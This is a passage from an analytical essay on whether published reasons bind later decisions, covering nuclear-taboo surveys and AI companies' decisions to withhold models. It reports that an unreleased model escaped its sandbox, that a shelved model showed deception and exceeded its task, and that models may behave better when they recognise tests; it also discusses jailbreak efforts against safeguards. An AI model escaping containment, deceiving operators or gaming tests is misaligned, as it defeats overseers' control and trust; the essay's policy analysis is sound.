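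In a survey experiment, respondents read about a planned strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. A nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success in every version, while the chance for a conventional strike varied. When the odds were equal, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance, about half did, which is a larger shift than a taboo should allow. Those who still objected mostly feared that using nuclear weapons would encourage others to use them against the United States or its allies.

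Like Henry Kissinger when he worried about nerve gas, these respondents feared setting a precedent and weren't following an existing one. But they assumed that precedents influence other governments, and the fear of setting one gives people who feel no moral horror of nuclear weapons a reason not to use them.

Later experiments mostly supported the finding that public aversion to using nuclear weapons is weak. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between continuing an invasion of Iran, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. A majority approved of the bombing. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino called the level of support "deeply troubling". Dill, Sagan and Valentino found broadly similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel in *Kettles of Hawks*,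 although support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose.

Schwartz (2024) ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, varying which country dropped a nuclear bomb. People were no more disapproving when an ally or partner dropped it than when their own government did. In *Lawfare*, he put support at between 37 and 54 per cent. Respondents were less willing to accept a nuclear attack by a country that was neither an ally nor a partner, but they were also less willing to accept a conventional attack by that country, so the difference is weak evidence about attitudes to nuclear weapons in particular.

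Other results suggest that people do treat some weapons as a special category. Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a hypothetical war with NATO. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, their support for nuclear use did not change significantly after the invasion of Ukraine, even though some of the Russian elite called for nuclear strikes. Schwartz points out that the scenario is a fairly easy test of the taboo because NATO could retaliate. Western Europeans' aversion to nuclear weapons may be less stable. *Hawks in the making?* compared the same Europeans' answers from September 2020 and June 2022 and found that they had become more willing to use nuclear weapons.

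When researchers described strikes on North Korea to 2,350 people in the United States and Britain, respondents recognised that nuclear weapons were more destructive and less discriminating than chemical weapons, but were more averse to chemical weapons. This is hard to explain by expected results alone. The long series of treaties against chemical weapons may have contributed, but people may also find poison repellent for unrelated reasons.

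Polls on the use of nuclear weapons can give very different results from experiments. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, think the two measure different things. People answering an ordinary poll give a considered opinion in the abstract, while people in an experiment imagine themselves in a crisis and respond more emotionally. Both results can be accurate, but the experiments are closer to the situation of a leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, who would be in a crisis.

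The surveys weaken part of Tannenwald's explanation. If about half the public would accept a nuclear strike that promised a military advantage, domestic opinion is a weak barrier. Schwartz's results also suggest that the public in allied countries would be less outraged than American officials have feared. But the surveys provide little evidence about the consciences of the few people who can order a strike. They may also misjudge what the public would accept, and a mistaken fear of outrage could restrain them as much as a correct one. The historical record and the experiments fit a strong norm among leaders better than a taboo that everyone shares.

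### Experiments on giving reasons

Freitas-Groff's study of referendums shows that decisions last, and the nuclear surveys concern a restraint that had no founding statement. Neither can show whether writing down the reason for a decision strengthens its hold on later choices. Fewer experiments come close to testing this, and most of those examine reasons for abandoning a commitment rather than reasons for making one.

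Reminders of the law are one exception. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Nuclear Taboo*, reports that 83 per cent of Americans consider the use of nuclear weapons illegal, a share that has been steady since 2017. In experiments, people became less willing to support nuclear or indiscriminate attacks when they were given information about international law or reminded of the weapons' inhumane effects. Both the rule and the humanitarian reason for it therefore appear to have some influence when somebody brings them up.

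CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* explains that Sagan and Valentino have since tested arguments for and against nuclear use in direct competition. This is more realistic than testing a reminder that nobody contradicts, because advocates of a strike would make their own arguments in a real crisis.

A larger body of research concerns leaders who go back on their word. Political scientists call the resulting loss of support at home an audience cost. In a 2012 study, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz told Americans about a president who threatened to use force and then backed down. Respondents judged the president less harshly if he said new information had changed his mind.

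*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues, 2015) compared public reactions to a president who failed to carry out a threat and a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then entered it. Both lost support, but the president who failed to carry out a threat lost more. New information reduced the penalty, especially for the president who had backed down. Respondents were largely concerned about whether anyone would believe American promises in future. The reaction to the broken promise to stay out is the most relevant finding for restrictions on technology, because it suggests that the public values consistency even when a government has promised not to do something.

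These results support Schauer's view that people who depart from an earlier position have to explain themselves, but they also suggest that a generic explanation can be enough. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that presidents could reduce the political damage from backing down by saying that it was "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this from Donald Trump, whose credibility they doubted. A president could say the same of nearly any reversal, though it would hardly satisfy an American court reviewing an agency's change of position.

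The experiments also don't vary whether the president in the story gives a reason when he makes a threat or promise, which is the feature that matters most for a recorded rationale. They vary what he says when he goes back on it. The public might judge a president more harshly for breaking a promise he had explained in detail, because critics could check his excuse against the explanation. It might also judge him less harshly if he could show that his original reason no longer applied.

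Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, came closer to the question with four preregistered experiments on legal decisions. They tested whether having to give reasons affects people's readiness to depart from a formal rule when following it would seem unfair. They also tested how an earlier ruling influences a later decision, and whether giving reasons changes that influence. In one situation, the earlier ruling departed from the rule in a hard case, and the rule caused no unfairness in the later case. In the other, the earlier ruling followed the rule in an easy case, and the later case was hard.

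Earlier researchers had studied whether writing reasons makes judges less prone to bias, but according to Katz and Zamir, none had examined how it affects departures from rules in hard cases. Legal theorists have long expected written reasons to make judges stick more closely to the law. It is also plausible that they make departures more likely, since a judge who has to write an opinion may find a respectable argument for an exception. Experiments can test which happens, but they can't easily reproduce the situation of an official who finds a predecessor's forty-year-old statement in a file while a minister waits for an answer.

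In a more direct test for technology policy, researchers would tell two groups of officials about the same halted technology but give only one group the published reason for halting it. Both groups would then decide whether to halt a new technology that shared the feature named in that reason. If the group that had read the reason halted the new technology more often, the reason would have caused the difference. The researchers could then repeat the test with a reason that officials knew to be a cover for a deal, to see whether sincerity matters as much in politics as Tamir supposes.

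## Decisions to withhold or restrict AI, and the reasons given

AI companies come closer than most institutions to testing whether their own recorded decisions constrain later ones. A company that withholds a model usually publishes its reasons, and within months it has to decide whether to release a more capable one. Lawmakers have also proposed and rejected rules for AI and recorded why. Their later decisions show how far those reasons guided them.

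### GPT-2 and what followed it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation and phishing. It also quoted its 2018 charter, which had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

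OpenAI avoided committing itself to much. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It said other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. When it released a version with 345 million parameters that May, it listed several more factors it had weighed, including demand for beneficial uses and how soon others might replicate the model. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI later found no malicious uses of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November.

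The next comparable case was GPT-3 in 2020, which was more than 100 times as large as the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. OpenAI did not let people download the model and instead sold access to it online. It gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, few people could run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. Misuse had been the main reason for withholding GPT-2, but the other two reasons would have justified restricting GPT-3 on their own. In August 2025 OpenAI let anyone download gpt-oss, a pair of models that write far better than GPT-2. It had tested whether malicious users could retrain the larger one to help with biological weapons or hacking, but it no longer treated convincing fake text as a reason to withhold a model.

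OpenAI's procedure for restricting a model lasted longer than its reason for the restriction. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought it was worth repeating both the staged release and the sharing with selected partners. Biologists had likewise reused the procedure of the 1975 Asilomar conference for subjects its organisers had excluded.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its public version

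In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at hacking. Without human help, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy contains the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risks, so Anthropic withheld a model that its own rules would have let it sell.

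Anthropic also said, in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs".

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It referred to the condition it had set in April and declared the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Separate AI systems check each request and pass risky ones to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, only to its existing partners. In the reason model's terms, Anthropic had distinguished its April decision. It had named the distinguishing factor in advance, much as American aviation officials did when they banned supersonic flight in 1973. Anthropic again split the public and restricted versions in September,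 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) presented the release as a rapid turnaround, from no adequate safeguards to a public version in under three months. The speed alone does not show that Anthropic ignored its reason for withholding the model, but only Anthropic decided whether the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reported that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards, and found none, but that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that would "reliably prevent misuse", but in June it conceded that probably nobody could rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to catch.

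The June restrictions went further in one respect than the reason given in April required. The system card had judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use Mythos Preview. Fable 5 nevertheless sends most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Anthropic said it was no longer sure its older, narrower filter was enough, partly because its models had become better at real laboratory problems such as predicting how a virus's shell assembles. Anthropic would have had little reason to add this restriction if it had only been looking for a way out of its April position.

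Anthropic may also have given up little by not releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April, because it might have struggled to serve the model that widely. In June it was still unsure that it had the computing capacity to keep Fable 5 in its subscription plans.

### OpenAI's pause and the shelved model

OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that two developments had increased its concern. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment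 in which researchers run it.

The 2025 version of the framework had called for a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so a written rule may have contributed to the pause. But OpenAI was also changing the rule, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on the day of the announcement. Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI relied on stronger protections against harmful hacking, as Anthropic had. When a company rewrites a rule while deciding a case under it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it followed the rule. The concern did place a burden on OpenAI, since Constantin put the extra computing needed for its new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

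On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). This was a new reason, since OpenAI could presumably have released the model with the protections it already used for GPT-6 Astra if hacking had been the only concern. OpenAI was also giving up something valuable, at least for a while, as people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

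Jain said that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". On Schauer's account of giving reasons, this statement commits OpenAI to more than it announced. If a deceptive model is also unsafe inside the company, withholding it from customers addresses only part of the danger, and critics can ask how OpenAI's own staff used it. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" (a stage in which a model learns from rewards). If OpenAI ever resumes a run without such a document, it will find it hard to reconcile that decision with the paper.

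OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI had meanwhile released two other 6.1 models, Sol and Terra, so it had shelved only one model of that generation. By releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI implied that the model met its standard for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same day, includes alignment testing and close monitoring of models inside the company, and says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

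The reason given in September therefore seems to have stayed in force, but it is hard to check how strictly OpenAI applied it. Jain named two kinds of bad behaviour but did not say how much of either would be acceptable. If she had named a test and a maximum rate of deception, anyone could have compared the two models. They would have needed the final version of GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI thought some early reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements.

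OpenAI may have had motives besides safety for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviewed about 160 sources on why organisations drop AI systems, then examined cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. It found that the reasons were often unrelated to ethics, such as a lack of money, poor data or weak support from leaders. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved it for commercial reasons alone.

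### California's computing threshold

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, giving a reason that should have made his next decision harder. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on "the most expensive and large-scale models". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

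A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It drops SB 1047's training-cost test and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Like SB 1047, it would not cover a small model that could help somebody design a virus.

Newsom's best defence is that SB 53 requires much less. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't forbid anyone to release a model. A crude threshold does less damage when the duties it triggers are light, and Newsom had also complained about the strictness of SB 1047. This is a legitimate way to distinguish the veto, but it doesn't answer his warning about false security, because light duties on the wrong models would give the public the same false reassurance.

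The legislature responded to Newsom's warning by promising to reconsider the threshold, but it did not change the number. In its findings it conceded that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law, and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has had more influence than any reason given for it. President Joe Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023 that required developers to report on their largest models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold survived in California law. When New York adopted its own law that December, Governor Kathy Hochul said it built on California's framework. Legislators seem to have treated the number as a focal point. Biden's order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models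 that learn mainly from biological sequences. California did not copy this lower threshold, though it would have met Newsom's objection quite well.

### A federal bill and the Manchester Compact

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

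Anthropic's conduct in April suggests how demanding this test is. It withheld Mythos Preview while concluding in the system card that catastrophic risks remained low. Under the proposed law, another company that wanted to sell a similar model could have used a conclusion like that against the government in court. It might still have lost, because the card's conclusion concerned weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and the government could have argued that mass hacking was a separate danger. Still, a company can have good reasons to withhold a model that would not satisfy a court.

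Under the bill, a judge who ruled on a blocked model would have set a precedent in the strict legal sense, which a company announcement cannot do. The first rulings on what "imminent" means would have affected every later case. If the government had lost the first case, it might have been slow to bring a second.

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

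The principle of 1868 accompanied a ban on one kind of bullet, so later lawyers had an example to compare new weapons with. If the compact declares that humans must keep control but doesn't name anything this forbids, governments will have no agreed example to argue from, and each may claim that its own systems comply. The principle's breadth might help it attract signatures, as it did in 1868.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by Business Quarter in December 2026, reported that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. This reason for waiting has no deadline, so ministers can repeat it every year if the talks drag on.

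### Public reasons as evidence in court

Company leaders who explain why AI should slow down now face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

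Under American antitrust law, each company may decide by itself to slow its AI development, but an agreement between competitors to do so may be illegal. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, beyond similar behaviour by several companies. Public statements are an obvious place to look for such facts. Good intentions may not be much of a defence, since in 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

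Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a waiver for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit gives companies another motive to explain their decisions narrowly and word their reasons carefully. A company that says its own model failed its own test has a reason to stop whatever its competitors do, but a statement that it will slow down when they do looks more like an offer to them. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers should have to show their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable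 AI* (2026). A law could impose such limits without an agreement between the companies.

### Drafting a halt to training

Suppose a company stops training a model and has to write down why. It could point to a danger it has measured:

> We have stopped training this model because, in 4 of 50 trials, it broke out of its sealed test environment without instructions to do so.

Or it could appeal to general uncertainty:

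> We have stopped training this model because nobody understands systems this capable well enough to know that continuing is safe.

The table applies each statement to three later cases.

| Later case | Measured danger | General uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| An equally capable model that never breaks out in testing | The company may train it | The company must halt it or cite something new in its favour |
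| A rival's model | The company must call it dangerous if it breaks out in the same test | The company implies that the rival should stop too |
| A request to resume training the first model | The company may resume once the model stays inside | There is no definite answer |

The measured reason lets the company train the safer model without contradicting itself, but how confidently it can call the model safer depends on how much testing it has done. Suppose the new model stayed inside in all 50 independent trials. A model that breaks out 8 per cent of the time, as the first one did, would do this about 1.5 per cent of the time, while one that breaks out 2 per cent of the time would do it about 36 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the company would need 299 trials without a breakout. Even that result would be weak evidence if the model recognises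 tests and behaves better during them, a possibility that Anthropic examined in Mythos Preview.

Under the second statement, the safer model is still a system that nobody understands well enough. The obvious way to distinguish it is to cite its clean test record. If that record counts in the model's favour, rather than only as the absence of a fault, the first good test result is enough to set the broad reason aside.

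Neither statement binds the rival, but both limit what the company can say about the rival's model. If the rival reports breakouts in the same test, the company can hardly defend the model or rent it for its own engineers. If the rival publishes no results, the reason based on the test doesn't apply to its model until somebody runs the test, which a government could require of everyone. The second statement applies to the rival immediately because it includes the word "nobody". Campaigners for a general halt would quote it, and lawyers in an antitrust suit might too.

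A rival's progress also gives the company an excuse to start again. The company can counter that excuse by recording that it knew its rivals might continue and stopped anyway. This would show that it had already judged the danger to be worse than falling behind. OpenAI has recorded something similar by describing its 2026 pause as a competitive disadvantage. A company could still argue that being overtaken completely is a new factor, but it would have to make that argument.

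When engineers ask to resume training the first model, the verb in the measured reason determines what they must fix. Because the statement says that the model "broke out", they could remove the reason for the halt by repairing the test environment so that the model no longer gets out, even if it tries as often as before. If the statement had said that the model "tried to break out", they would have had to change the model. The second statement gives no condition for resuming training, so a board could refuse forever or declare itself satisfied within a week, and nobody could show from the record that it was wrong.

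The case for wording a commitment broadly is that nobody knows which danger will appear next. OpenAI was worried about hacking in August 2026 and about deception in September. A company whose commitment covered only breakouts could still train a model that stayed in its environment and lied to its operators. Engineers may also train a model to pass a particular test without removing the danger it was meant to detect.

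However, a company that gives a very broad reason will probably abandon it, because it covers so many later cases. OpenAI's worry in 2019 about convincing fake text applied to nearly every language model that followed, and developers released them anyway. General uncertainty about safety would be a reason to withhold every more capable model. It would also fail the test in Anthropic's draft bill, because not knowing whether a model is safe does not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

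A company could instead name a fairly broad danger and use the measurement as evidence of it:

> We have stopped training this model because it acts outside human control. In 4 of 50 trials, it tried to leave its test environment without being told to. We will not resume until it makes no such attempt in 299 trials. We are stopping even though our rivals may continue.

Unlike a sunset clause, this reason ties the end of the halt to evidence. It would also cover a later model that deceived its operators to escape their control, even though the company had tested only for breakouts. The drafters would need to present those tests as evidence, not as a second reason, because a reason that combined the two would commit the company to less.
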